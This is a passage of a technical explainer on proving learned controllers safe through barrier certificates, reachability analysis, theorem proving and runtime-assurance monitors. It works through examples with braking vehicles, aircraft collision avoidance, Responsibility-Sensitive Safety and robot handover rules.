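In the example, −V̇ is 0.2x² + 2v², which can't be negative because it is a sum of squares. Sum-of-squares programming uses this property to search for certificates. The engineer chooses the degree of the polynomial, and software looks for coefficients that allow every quantity that must not be negative to be written as a sum of squares. This turns the search into a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

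The method generally needs polynomial equations of motion, and the problem grows quickly with the number of state variables. For a polynomial of degree six, the matrix the software must find has 10 rows with two state variables and 455 with twelve. A failed search does not prove that the fallback is unsafe, because a certificate of higher degree may exist and because some polynomials are never negative without being sums of squares. Solvers also work with rounded numbers, so someone has to check the result exactly.

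An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold, can do this check by searching for a state that violates one of the certificate's conditions. If it proves that no such state exists, the condition holds. Some solvers can also return the result that a state either violates the condition or comes within a small tolerance of violating it, which neither proves nor refutes the condition.

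*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates finding a certificate from checking it. A language model proposes the certificate and, where the plant needs one, a controller. SMT solvers then check each condition, and any they can't settle go to Lean, a proof assistant in which a small, trusted core checks every step of a proof. The language model doesn't have to be reliable, because the system accepts a certificate only after every condition has passed.

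One of their examples has two state variables, starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², whose edge is a circle of radius 1. This gave four conditions to prove:

1. The commands stay within their limits.
2. B is zero or more at every starting state.
3. B is negative at every unsafe state.
4. B rises wherever it is zero.

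SMT solvers proved the first three. The fourth contained a cosine and had no bounds on the variables, and the only applicable solver timed out. Lean accepted the language model's third attempt at a proof, which showed that B rises at a rate of at least 0.3 on the circle. The argument about the box lacked the condition on commands.

The system verified 81 of 105 test problems, and SMT solvers alone would have left 22 of those 81 unresolved. Cao and colleagues also found that earlier collections of test problems consisted mostly of small polynomial systems, which suit the solvers but are less representative of engineering problems. After removing duplicates and unsuitable cases, they kept only seven of the 29 entries with five or more state variables.

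### Computing every state the plant can reach

Reachability analysis can prove the fallback safe without a certificate. It starts from a set of states and computes a set that is certain to contain every state the plant can reach at the next step under any permitted disturbance. Repeating this step gives a tube that contains all the plant's possible paths, so the plant avoids every obstacle if the tube does.

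For the drone that had seven collisions in a million flights, Nath and colleagues' tube overlapped the obstacle, so the analysis showed at once that the flight might be unsafe. As with ReachECO, this may be a false alarm, because the tube overestimates where the plant can go. The overestimate tends to grow with time and with the size of any neural network in the loop. Nath and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred neurons.

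They also verified a simulated drone with 12 state variables, which a small neural network steered along a planned path. Verifying five seconds of flight took about 36 minutes of computing. To show that the drone stays safe after that, the tube of reachable states also has to end in a safe state, such as a stable hover.

Another version of reachability solves Hamilton-Jacobi equations on a grid, working backwards from the unsafe states much as the computation of a shield does. It can approximate the viability kernel, but the grid grows as quickly as a shield's table. With 100 points per variable, six variables need a trillion points.

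### Proving a train's brakes with symbols

The other methods mostly work with particular numbers. In a theorem prover, an engineer can prove a result for any braking rate B, acceleration A and control period T, then fill in the values later. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use a logic for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. Their basic example is a train that has to stop before a point e on the track. The invariant is

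x + v²/2B ≤ e,

which is the wall formula again if B is 1 and e is 0. The computer decides only once every T seconds, so the train may accelerate only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e.

The left-hand side is the distance the train covers while accelerating for one control period plus the distance it then needs to stop. With A and B both 1, a train eight metres from the wall may accelerate at speeds up to 3.80 metres per second if the control period is a tenth of a second, but only up to 2.24 if it is one second.

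Feng and colleagues then drop the assumption that the braking strength is known exactly. The true acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield starts with cautious bounds on both and tightens them as it measures the train's motion. If θ is at least 0.8 and φ at most 0.1, a braking command of 1 gives a deceleration of at least 0.7, and stopping from a speed of 4 takes at most 11.4 metres. If measurements raise the guaranteed deceleration to 0.9, the maximum stopping distance falls to 8.9 metres. The proof requires that tightening the bounds never causes a state that counted as safe to count as unsafe.

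Because the measurements are noisy, the bounds may be wrong, so the guarantee holds only with some probability. The designer limits the total probability of error, and a learned policy can choose how to divide it among the decisions in an episode. The policy must choose before seeing the measured values, because otherwise it could select favourable ones and make the statistics invalid. In most of their tests, Feng and colleagues allowed an error probability of one in ten million per episode, which adds up to as much as one in ten over a million episodes.

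In simulations by Feng and colleagues, the shielded controllers never crashed, while the unshielded ones crashed between about 94 and 987 times during training, depending on the task. On irregular tracks, controllers with the adaptive shield scored 9.1 on average, compared with 5.8 with a fixed shield and 10.0 with no shield. The simulations satisfied the theorem's premises, so the absence of crashes is not evidence about a real train. Feng and colleagues state that the shield guarantees nothing if the model of the plant or of the measurement noise is wrong.

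Theorem proving takes skilled work. In Feng and colleagues' four case studies, 27 of the 32 statements to be proved needed little or no human help, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour. Proposals from language models, such as those in Cao and colleagues' system, may reduce this work further. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) describes a language model trained specifically to write barrier certificates as formulas.

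| Method | What a successful result proves | Systems it suits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function | The plant stays in a set and, if V always falls, settles at a target | Fallbacks that bring the plant to rest | Someone has to find the function |
| Barrier certificate | The plant never enters an unsafe state | Also fallbacks that keep moving, such as a holding circle | Someone has to find the function |
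| Sum-of-squares search | Finds a Lyapunov function or barrier certificate | Polynomial equations with few variables | Size of the problem, rounding in the solver |
| Reachability | The plant avoids unsafe states for a fixed time | Nonlinear plants, small neural networks | The computed set grows too large |
| Theorem proving | Any property that the engineer can state in the logic | Computer decisions combined with continuous motion | Skilled labour |

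### A verified fallback for aircraft

In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built a working fallback from a safety proof. The fallback is for ACAS X, the FAA's new collision-avoidance system, which advises pilots to climb or descend. ACAS X takes most of its advice from a table that a computer optimised to balance safety against unnecessary alerts. Earlier analysis had found situations where ACAS X didn't give safe advice that was available.

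The fallback chooses from seven plans, each with one or two instructions for the pilot. One plan is to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then at 2,500 or more. For each plan, the program computes the smallest vertical distance that could separate the two aircraft when their paths cross, allowing for a range of accelerations and a delay before the pilot responds. If a plan guarantees more than 100 feet, the aircraft can't come within the distance that the FAA counts as a near mid-air collision. If no plan does, the fallback chooses the one with the largest guaranteed distance.

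Kouskoulas and colleagues proved this calculation correct in the proof assistant Coq, then used Coq to generate the program's core functions from the proved definitions. They tested the fallback in simulated encounters chosen because a pilot who followed ACAS X's advice would still collide. When the sensors met the proof's assumptions, the fallback prevented every near collision.

A further test added realistic sensor noise, while the fallback still assumed perfect sensors. ACAS X alone had a near collision in about 90% of these encounters. Adding the fallback's assessment to its decision reduced the rate to about 45%. The fallback still helped, but its proof no longer guaranteed safety because the sensors were noisy.

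The combined system was also compensatory, because the fallback's output entered ACAS X as one more cost, which other costs could outweigh. The fallback alone did better than the combination. In 500,000 more ordinary encounters, the combination reduced the probability of a near collision by only 3.6%, because dangerous situations of the chosen kind are rare in normal traffic.

The laboratory later applied the approach to keeping experimental aircraft inside their test range. But *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) explains that a fallback and a main controller can interfere with each other until the aircraft makes no progress towards its goal. The team therefore also began to verify small neural networks directly.

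### A backup with a deadline

Invariance alone doesn't ensure that the plant returns to normal operation quickly. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, design backup controllers that also have to meet a deadline. They convert the deadline into a minimum rate at which V must shrink. If the farthest safe state is at distance R from the target, the nearest edge of the normal operating region is at distance r, and k control periods remain, V must lose at least the fraction

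1 − (r/R)^(2/k)

in each period. If r is a fifth of R and the controller acts every 50 milliseconds, a deadline of 2.5 seconds requires V to fall by 6.2% per period, and a deadline of one second requires 14.9%. The software then searches for the controller with the largest ellipse-shaped invariant set that fits within the constraints.

A design took about 0.43 seconds to compute on an ordinary processor. For a simulated inverted pendulum, the method found eight usable backups with a 2.5-second deadline and three with a two-second deadline. With a one-second deadline, the invariant sets were too small to use.

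The guarantee has several gaps. The method replaces the plant's equations with a linear approximation near one operating point, so the proof weakens as the plant moves away from it. The search constraints don't limit the command, the same omission as in the box example. The deadline formula also assumes that the distance from the target shrinks in step with V, which is exact only if the curves of equal V are circles. If they are ellipses three times as long as wide, the plant could be up to three times as far from the target at the deadline as the formula predicts. Adhikary and Dey tested the backups only in simulation.

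### Learned certificates

A neural network can also serve as the certificate, as in the spacecraft docking proof. It can take shapes that a low-degree polynomial can't, and it works with equations of motion that aren't polynomial. Training adjusts the network until the barrier conditions hold at the training states, but they may fail at states in between.

Nath and colleagues compared their method with a safety filter built on such a network. The filter kept a simulated wheeled robot safe in only 46.4% of 1,000 runs as it followed a planned path. They attribute this to the usual practice of enforcing the conditions only at sampled states. The figure comes from one task and from the developers of a competing method, so it doesn't establish a typical failure rate for learned filters. But a single unsafe run from a state that the certificate counts as safe refutes the certificate.

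A learned certificate therefore needs its own proof. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the proof must show. The network's output must be negative at every state outside the allowable set. Wherever the output is zero or more, some permitted command must satisfy the inequality that safety filters use. If the fallback is fixed, the command it issues must satisfy that inequality.

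This check is harder than the training. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most methods rely heavily on SMT solvers, whose running time grows exponentially on deep networks. Vertovec and colleagues instead divide the state space into small cells. In each cell, they replace the network, its slope and the equations of motion with linear upper and lower bounds. If the worst values within the bounds satisfy the conditions, the cell passes. Otherwise, the program divides the cell further and checks the pieces. They report that this method handles larger networks than SMT-based methods can.

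Nath and colleagues keep the part that needs verifying small. A large model plans paths, but a network of at most 100 neurons steers the robot along them, and the robot may use only paths for which reachability analysis has found no collision. In one test, a model that works from images and text planned the paths, and only 16% of 50 runs were safe when the robot followed them unchecked. The analysis proved the chosen paths safe from every starting state in the test. The proof covers a limited stretch of time, a stated range of starting states and disturbances up to a fixed size.

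### From the model to the running program

All these proofs concern equations, but the plant responds to a computer that acts at intervals, rounds its numbers and sometimes runs late.

**Discretisation.** The proof for the box example assumes that the command changes continuously with the state, but a computer holds each command until it calculates the next. If it updates u = −x − v less often than every two seconds, small disturbances grow, even though V provably falls in the continuous model. The engineer has to prove the result for the actual control period, as Feng and colleagues do for the train.

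A monitor that simulates the fallback checks the predicted path only at separate points. If the vehicle is moving at 20 metres per second and the monitor checks ten points for each second of predicted travel, the points are two metres apart, and the monitor could miss a narrow post between them. Hobbs and colleagues consider such checks good enough for most practical purposes but not strictly a proof. The engineer can fix this by adding a margin for how far the vehicle can travel between points.

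Proofs usually use real numbers with unlimited precision, but processors have to round them. In common 32-bit arithmetic, a speed of 4.0000001 becomes 4. The program would then calculate h = 0 at eight metres from the wall and accept an unrecoverable state. The error hardly matters here, because the vehicle would touch the wall at less than a millimetre per second.

Accumulated errors can have serious consequences. *HELIX* (2026), a work on the verified compilation of control programs, cites the US government's report on the best-known case, the Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in 1991. The battery's clock counted tenths of a second, which binary numbers can't represent exactly. After the battery had run for about 100 hours, the error had reached a third of a second, long enough for an incoming Scud to travel more than half a kilometre. The battery failed to engage the Scud, which killed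 28 soldiers.

*Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code* (2025) shows how to include rounding in a proof. It calculates the largest rounding error that can occur inside the invariant ellipse, adjusts the ellipse to allow for it, and proves that the adjusted condition still holds, so the result applies to the program as it runs.

A programmer can make a mistake when copying a formula by hand, and a compiler can make one when translating the program into machine instructions. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes VeriPhy, a tool that turns a verified model into machine code and proves each step correct, including the step from real numbers to computer arithmetic. The resulting code is a wrapper that checks and corrects the commands of an unverified controller.

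Other tools cover part of the path from a verified model to machine code. *HyPLC* (2019) translates verified models into code for the programmable controllers used in factories, and existing code back into models. Translating code into a model is useful because factory code contains no description of the plant, so checking the code alone can't show whether a tank will overflow. *From Design to Implementation* (2013) presents a generator that writes the controller's mathematical properties into the code as annotations, which separate tools can check. HELIX produces code in an intermediate language, so the final translation into machine instructions needs separate evidence that it is correct.

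An assessor should check which parts of a fallback the proofs cover. In the Johns Hopkins fallback, Coq generated the core functions, but Kouskoulas and colleagues wrapped them in further code to handle events that the model excludes. The proof of the core doesn't rule out errors in that wrapper.

**Execution time.** A proof for a control period of 50 milliseconds assumes that a new command arrives every 50 milliseconds. An average running time does not establish this, because some runs take longer than the average. The engineer needs the fallback's worst-case execution time on the actual processor, plus the longest time other programs can delay it. Adhikary and Dey call this sum the worst-case response time.

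Suppose the fallback needs up to 12 milliseconds of processor time, and a higher-priority sensor program runs for 3 milliseconds in every 10. The sensor program can interrupt the fallback twice, so the fallback's worst-case response time is 18 milliseconds. If the learned controller runs on the same processor for 40 milliseconds in every 100 and also has priority over the fallback, the worst-case response time rises to 76 milliseconds, and the fallback can miss its deadline even though its code hasn't changed.

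### Checking the premises during operation

Some premises can become false after the proof is finished, for instance when brakes wear. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) derive monitors from the proof to check whether the plant still behaves like the model. They point out that such a monitor needs a proof too, because without one it is unclear what passing the check implies about safety. A fallback has to respond when a check fails.

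This works only if the monitor detects the problem early enough. If the vehicle at −8 starts braking from a speed of 4 and the monitor then detects that the brakes deliver only 0.9, the collision is already unavoidable. The engineer has to test the brakes beforehand or base the proof on a braking rate that worn brakes can still reach.

An assessor should therefore ask for every premise in writing, with the evidence for it. For the vehicle at the wall, the list could look like this, with example numbers.

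| Premise | Wording for the vehicle | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | The front bumper never passes position 0 | Link to the hazard it prevents |
| Starting states | The fallback takes over only where the proved h is zero or more | Proof of the monitor's switching rule |
| Equations of motion | The vehicle moves in a straight line and obeys v̇ = u plus the stated disturbance | Road tests across the operating domain |
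| Command limits | The brakes deliver at least 1 m/s² with full load and worn pads, and the fallback never relies on more | Brake measurements, and a proof about the command |
| Disturbances | Slope and wind together add at most 0.1 m/s² towards the wall | Survey of the site, and a proof that includes this value |
| Surroundings | The wall doesn't move, and nothing else enters the path | Limits on where the vehicle may operate |
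| Sensor error | Position and speed are correct to within stated amounts | Sensor tests, and a proof that includes the errors |
| Timing | A new command takes effect at least every 50 milliseconds, after no more than a stated reaction delay | Worst-case response time on the actual processor |
| Arithmetic | Rounding changes h by no more than a stated amount | Error analysis of the program as compiled |
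| Code | The running program matches the proved model | List of the proved steps, and of the tools that someone has to trust |
| Certificate | The barrier conditions hold at every state, not only at samples | Result from an independent checker |
| Final state | The brakes hold the vehicle after it stops | Test of the parking brake on the steepest slope |
| Probabilities | Any accepted chance of error covers every trip in the fleet's lifetime | Calculation of the total |
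| Changes in service | Someone detects a false premise before the fallback needs it | Inspection schedule, monitor and planned response |

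## Setting the point at which control is handed over

The monitor must hand over control while the plant is still in a recoverable state, because the proof that the fallback works covers only those states. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of learned control in mobile phone networks, describes a monitor that trips outside the recoverable set as "late by construction". The trigger boundary must lie far enough inside the set to allow for anything the learned controller could do before the fallback takes effect. Since nobody has proved anything about that controller, the engineer has to assume the worst command the actuators allow.

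### The delay rule

Several delays add up. The monitor's estimate of the state is already e seconds old when it makes a check, because measuring and estimating take time. If the check passes, the learned controller stays in charge until the next one, Δ seconds later. If that one fails, the fallback needs c seconds to compute a command and the actuators need b seconds to carry it out. The total is

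T = e + Δ + c + b.

The monitor may leave the learned controller in charge only if every state the plant could reach within T under any commands lies in the recoverable set. Checking only the state at the end of T isn't enough, because the plant might break a constraint before then.

The car approaching the stationary lorry at 20 metres per second needs 33.3 metres to stop with brakes that deliver 6 metres per second squared. Suppose T is 0.3 seconds: 0.05 for estimating the state, 0.1 between checks, 0.05 for computing and 0.1 for the brakes. The worst the learned controller can do in that time is accelerate, at 3 metres per second squared. The car then covers 6.1 metres, reaches 20.9 metres per second and needs another 36.4 metres to stop, so the trigger must lie at least 42.5 metres from the lorry. For speed v, acceleration A and braking rate B, the trigger distance is

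D = vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B.

This is the same condition as the earlier one for the train, except that the whole delay replaces the control period. If the learned controller held its speed, the delay would add six metres to the stopping distance. If it accelerated fully, the stopping distance would grow by another 3.2 metres. Each further tenth of a second of delay adds about three metres.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a framework for programming robots, uses a version of this rule in which a monitor with period Δ looks 2Δ ahead. The first Δ covers the wait for the next check, and the second covers the wait for the fallback, which must run at least once every Δ. In the paper's drone example, the monitor runs every 150 milliseconds and so looks 300 milliseconds ahead. The rule has no separate term for delays from old measurements or slow actuators, so an engineer has to add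 those delays.

The engineer could set the trigger closer to the danger by analysing what the learned controller would really do, but would then have to repeat that analysis after every retraining.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* also requires the fallback to have stronger actuators than the learned controller, so that it can undo what that controller did. This is too strict as a general rule. In the earlier example of the vehicle and the wall, both controllers have the same actuator limit of 1, and the fallback still stops the vehicle if it takes over early enough.

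### What a margin buys and what it costs

Now suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared. A monitor that triggers at 42.5 metres leaves 36.4 metres to stop a car travelling at 20.9 metres per second. The car hits the lorry at about 12 metres per second, or 43 kilometres per hour.

A trigger at 60.7 metres would prevent this collision, but on a dry road the fallback would then intervene 18 metres, or almost a second, earlier than necessary. On a dry road, those 18 metres would also allow for about half a second of extra delay. They aren't enough for a wet road and a slow computer at once, so an engineer who expects both has to calculate the trigger distance for the two combined.

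Early interventions can also make users distrust the system. In a 1995 study, before the F-16 had its automatic ground-avoidance system, researchers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers used the results to decide that a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot thought that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, which would leave them with no protection.

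Some machines have little room for a margin. *Delay-Certified Readiness Barriers for Overactuated Multirotor Allocation Without Lipschitz Constants* (2026) examines drones whose rotors respond to commands after a varying delay. In one earlier design for a six-rotor drone, the margin needed to cover the delay reached the drone's normal operating level at a delay of just 0.63 milliseconds. Predicting the state at the moment the command takes effect compensates for the usual delay, but the variation still needs a margin.

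When several recovery manoeuvres are available, a popular approach is to wait until only one still works and start it just before it is too late. This interrupts the learned controller as little as possible, but if the delay is longer than expected, no manoeuvre is left. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) instead chooses the switching time by optimisation, scoring how recoverable the plant is and how much a short period under the fallback would improve this. The search excludes every moment after the predicted path first leaves the region covered by the proof, even if the path later returns.

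### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The same calculation applied to two moving cars gives a well-known rule for automated driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) while at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. A car at speed v behind another at speed w must keep a distance of at least

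vρ + Aρ²/2 + (v + Aρ)²/2B − w²/2M,

or zero if the result is negative. Here ρ is the response time, A the greatest acceleration during it, B the braking that the rear car guarantees, and M the hardest braking it expects from the car in front.

Behind the stationary lorry, the last term is zero and the formula gives 42.5 metres again. If the lorry is moving at 20 metres per second and brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared, it needs at least 25 metres to stop, so a gap of 17.5 metres is enough.

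When the gap becomes too small, the rear car may do anything within its acceleration limit for ρ seconds. It must then brake at a rate of at least B until the gap is safe again, and if it stops first, it must stay stopped. The proof is by induction over these episodes. Each episode starts at a safe distance and ends with a safe gap or a standstill, and the formula rules out a collision in between.

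*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) presents RSS more as a way to break safety down into concrete, checkable conditions than as a guide to how to drive. This makes RSS suitable for monitoring a learned driver.

The weak point is M, the assumed limit on how hard the lorry can brake. If the lorry brakes at 10 metres per second squared, it stops in 20 metres and the car runs into it at about 7.7 metres per second. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that the proof fails in this case and that the rear car can't know how hard the front one can brake. An unlimited M would avoid the problem, but the car would have to treat all traffic ahead as stationary. At 20 metres per second that means a gap of more than two seconds, which they say would not allow a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values. A legal value for M would help decide who was to blame for a crash,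 but the lorry could still brake harder than that value.

RSS relies even more on other drivers when two cars approach each other in the same lane, because it assumes that both will brake. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies RSS for this case and for one car following another. If the oncoming driver doesn't brake, no distance is enough, since that car will eventually reach the one that has stopped.

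RSS therefore guarantees that a car will not cause a collision, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it will never be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop the cars around it from hitting it. If the constraint is to avoid every collision, the proof holds only in an operating domain where other drivers behave as RSS assumes.

### Proving that the monitor checks often enough

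A monitor that checks ten times a second could miss a danger that comes and goes between checks. Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, use software to prove that this can't happen. They sort states into four levels of risk: safer, safe, unsafe and bad. The fallback takes over at "safe", and the learned controller resumes at "safer".

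Two things must be proved: that the plant can't pass through a bad state unnoticed between checks, and that the fallback brings it from "safe" to "safer" within a set number of checks without entering a bad state. If the first holds and the plant can't skip the "safe" level between checks, the second needs to be proved only for a single recovery. The software searches for a counterexample among all the speeds, positions and accelerations that the scenario allows. The search is complete, so finding none is a proof.

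Nigam and Talcott define the levels for cars following one another with the RSS formula, using response times of one, two and three control periods. With a period of 0.1 seconds, the car approaching the stationary lorry would have boundaries at 36.4, 39.4 and 42.5 metres. When the car is more than 42.5 metres away, the monitor can be wrong about the risk at two checks in a row before the car reaches a bad state.

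The engineer proposes the interval between checks, since the software doesn't calculate it, and shortens it or changes the boundaries if the proof fails. Nigam and Talcott used 0.1 seconds throughout. In their pedestrian crossing scenario, the first attempt failed for a car moving very slowly half a metre from the crossing, because the boundaries depended on speed and almost coincided at very low speeds. They then counted very slow and very distant cars as "safer", and could prove that the fallback recovered within five checks, but not within four.

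With the RSS levels, the software proved the interval adequate only when the car in front braked at no more than 2 metres per second squared, which is ordinary braking. For limits of 5 and 8 metres per second squared, it found no answer within an hour. Hard braking, the most dangerous case, is therefore left without a proof, although running out of time doesn't show that the interval is too long.

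### Switching rules from a barrier certificate

The monitor can also work directly with h, the function that falls to zero at the edge of the recoverable set. The fallback should act when

h(x) ≤ ε,

where ε is the margin. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues prints this inequality the wrong way round, as h(x) ≥ ε. Together with its switching rule, the printed version would put the fallback in charge deep inside the set and the learned controller in charge near the edge. The tutorial's condition for a simulated fallback has the same error. In the correct version, the fallback acts if any predicted state comes too close to a constraint, or if the path doesn't end safely inside the backup set.

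The margin has to cover the furthest h can fall during the delay. For the car, where h is d − v²/2B, the largest fall is 0.45v + 0.2 metres. That is 4.7 metres at 10 metres per second, 9.2 at 20 and 13.7 at 30. A fixed margin for all speeds up to 30 would have to be 13.7 metres, which would make the fallback intervene much too early in slow traffic.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, calculate the fall separately for each command. Their learned controller is a neural network that regulates voltage in a small local power grid. From the current rates of change, the monitor predicts the value of h one control period η ahead:

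ĥ = h + ηḣ + η²ḧ/2 + …

It then subtracts λ, an upper bound on the error from cutting the series short. The fallback takes over if ĥ − λ is zero or less, or if the state might leave the range in which λ is valid.

Suppose the car's control period is 0.3 seconds. If the network proposes full acceleration, ḣ is −30 and ḧ is −4.5, so h will fall by 9.2 metres and the trigger lies at 42.5 metres as before. If the network proposes a steady speed, h will fall by only 6 metres, so the trigger can move in to 39.3 metres. This gain requires the network's command to stay the same for the whole period.

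The proof has a gap because Damare and colleagues treat the predicted value of h at the end of the period as a lower bound for the whole period. This is correct if h falls steadily, but h can also dip below zero and recover, for example when a vehicle cuts across the corner of a forbidden zone. An engineer should instead test the lowest value of h during the period.

### Choosing the region by context

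A recoverable set that has to be valid in all conditions can be very small. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) instead fits the set to current conditions. The paper's delivery robot must stay within a metre of its path, and the states from which its fallback can recover depend on how sharply the path bends.

Before deployment, a program divides the possible curvatures into narrow bands and computes a recoverable set for each, which takes about 100 minutes per fallback. During operation, the monitor estimates which bands the path ahead falls into and requires the predicted state to lie in the sets for all of them. On a gentle bend it doesn't check the sets for sharp bends, so the learned controller can stay in control in more states. The guarantee depends on a correct estimate of the curvature for the whole recovery.

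The robot issues a command every 0.05 seconds. Looking one command ahead kept it within 0.98 metres of its path in 4,000 simulated runs with deliberate faults. The simulation used the same equations as the proof. Jäger and colleagues then repeated the test on the real robot with three curvatures, using each of two fallbacks alone and both together.

| Look-ahead | Largest deviation of the real robot |
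|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 11.4 metres |
| 0.25 seconds | 2.3 metres |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.1 metres |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.7 metres |

Jäger and colleagues attribute the difference to behaviour missing from the model and suggest adding wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits. Computing time does not explain it, since the monitor never needed more than 4.2 milliseconds for a decision. For now, the look-ahead comes from experiments, so there is no proof that 0.75 seconds is enough on another surface or with a heavier load.

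In the final test, a neural network that had learned from a human driver steered the robot along an urban track three times. The look-ahead was 0.6 seconds, between a value that had failed and one that had worked. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres and needed about one short intervention per run. Three runs with so few interventions are weak evidence that the trigger is set correctly.

### Handing control back

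An unlatched monitor returns control as soon as the trigger condition no longer holds, while a latched one returns it only when a separate release condition is met. Hobbs and colleagues give examples such as a fixed time, a particular state, or an operator's decision after investigating the problem. The F-16's system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is no longer on course to hit the ground.

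In the car example, an unlatched design can switch rapidly between the learned driver and the fallback. Suppose the fallback takes over at 42.5 metres and the brakes respond at once. A tenth of a second later, the car is travelling at 19.4 metres per second, 40.6 metres from the lorry. The trigger distance at that speed is 40.3 metres, so the monitor returns control to the learned driver. If the learned driver accelerates again, the next check triggers the fallback again. The car stays recoverable, but it lurches between accelerating and full braking.

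A gap between the trigger and release conditions, known as hysteresis, prevents this. If release requires twice the margin that triggers the fallback, the car brakes to about 9.8 metres per second before the learned driver gets control back. This makes the ride smoother but halves the car's speed.

Desai and colleagues set two conditions for returning control to the learned controller. First, the monitor may return control only in states from which no command can take the plant out of the recoverable set within 2Δ. Second, the fallback must be certain to reach such states eventually, or the learned controller might never regain control. The first condition makes the return safe but guarantees the learned controller only one period in charge, so the engineer may still have to add a gap.

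Damare and colleagues return control to the network when h is large compared with its rate of change, so that h will probably stay positive for several periods. This rule doesn't work for the car if the monitor uses the rate under the fallback, because h stays constant under full braking and the condition holds immediately. They regard the return rule as irrelevant to safety, but their decision logic doesn't test the network's first command at the moment of return. A car with h at five metres could then accelerate for 0.3 seconds, which would reduce h by 9.2 metres. The monitor should apply the trigger test to the first command as well.

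Another way to soften the switch is to blend the two commands, giving the fallback a larger share as danger approaches. Jäger and colleagues warn that the commands can cancel each other out. For example, if one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the blended command may steer straight into it. A proof about the fallback alone also doesn't cover the blend.

Switching between fallbacks also needs care. Jäger and colleagues allow a switch only to a fallback that recovers faster, which limits the number of switches. Even so, at a look-ahead of half a second, the real robot strayed more than a metre from its path only when it used both fallbacks, and it did so when switching directly to the faster one. Adhikary and Dey allow a switch only to a fallback whose own invariant set contains the current state. Each fallback has its own function V, so their proof of the recovery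 deadline has to allow for possible jumps in V's value at a switch.

### What the fallback inherits

The car's state in these calculations consists of position and speed, but a fallback also starts with the actuators where the learned controller left them. If the front wheels are turned by ten degrees and the steering moves at 20 degrees per second, they take half a second to straighten, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels ten metres. Brakes that take 0.2 seconds to build evenly to full force add about as much stopping distance as an extra delay of 0.1 seconds. The engineer can include the actuator's position in the state or add its worst-case effect to the delay.

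Some of the learned controller's commands may still be on their way to the actuators when the fallback takes over. In the model used by *Delay-Certified Readiness Barriers for Overactuated Multirotor Allocation Without Lipschitz Constants*, each rotor can switch to a new command at a slightly different moment, so some rotors may briefly follow the learned controller while others already follow the fallback. Neither controller issued that combination of commands, so the proof has to cover it separately.

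A fallback may also have memory. Many controllers keep a running total of past errors, called an integral term, to correct steady disturbances such as wind. If the fallback runs in the background while the learned controller flies the aircraft, this total can keep growing because the fallback's corrections have no effect. Suppose an aircraft spends 20 seconds banked five degrees away from the fallback's target angle, and the fallback multiplies the total by 0.1 per second. Its first command will then be ten degrees off. Engineers can reset the total at the handover or continually adjust it so that the fallback's command matches the one in use, but the proof must include whichever method they choose. A fallback that only brakes as hard as it can has no such memory.

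The learned controller can have the same problem when it regains control. If it chooses commands partly from its recent history, it needs a record of what the fallback did. Otherwise, it will act as if the actuators had carried out its own commands.

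## Checking that the monitor can see the danger

The trigger distance for the car and the stationary lorry is useful only if the monitor can locate the lorry. Most guarantees for runtime assurance assume that the monitor has the plant's true state, or an estimate whose error stays within known limits. In a chemical reactor, thermometers and pressure gauges measure the state fairly directly, so engineers can usually justify that assumption. A car has no instrument that directly measures the distance to the nearest thing it must not hit, so software has to infer it from camera images, radar echoes and laser returns. The best software for this is usually a neural network. The assumption is therefore weakest in systems like this one, where learning is most useful.

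### Guards and models of the world

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses "guard" for a simpler component that keeps a learned one within safe limits. A guard relies on a model of its surroundings to determine what is safe, so it can be no better than that model. A drone's geofence, for example, needs only the drone's position and a stored boundary, and engineers can verify both by conventional means. A guard for a self-driving car needs the positions and directions of other road users, which it usually gets from a neural network, the same kind of component it is supposed to keep within safe limits.

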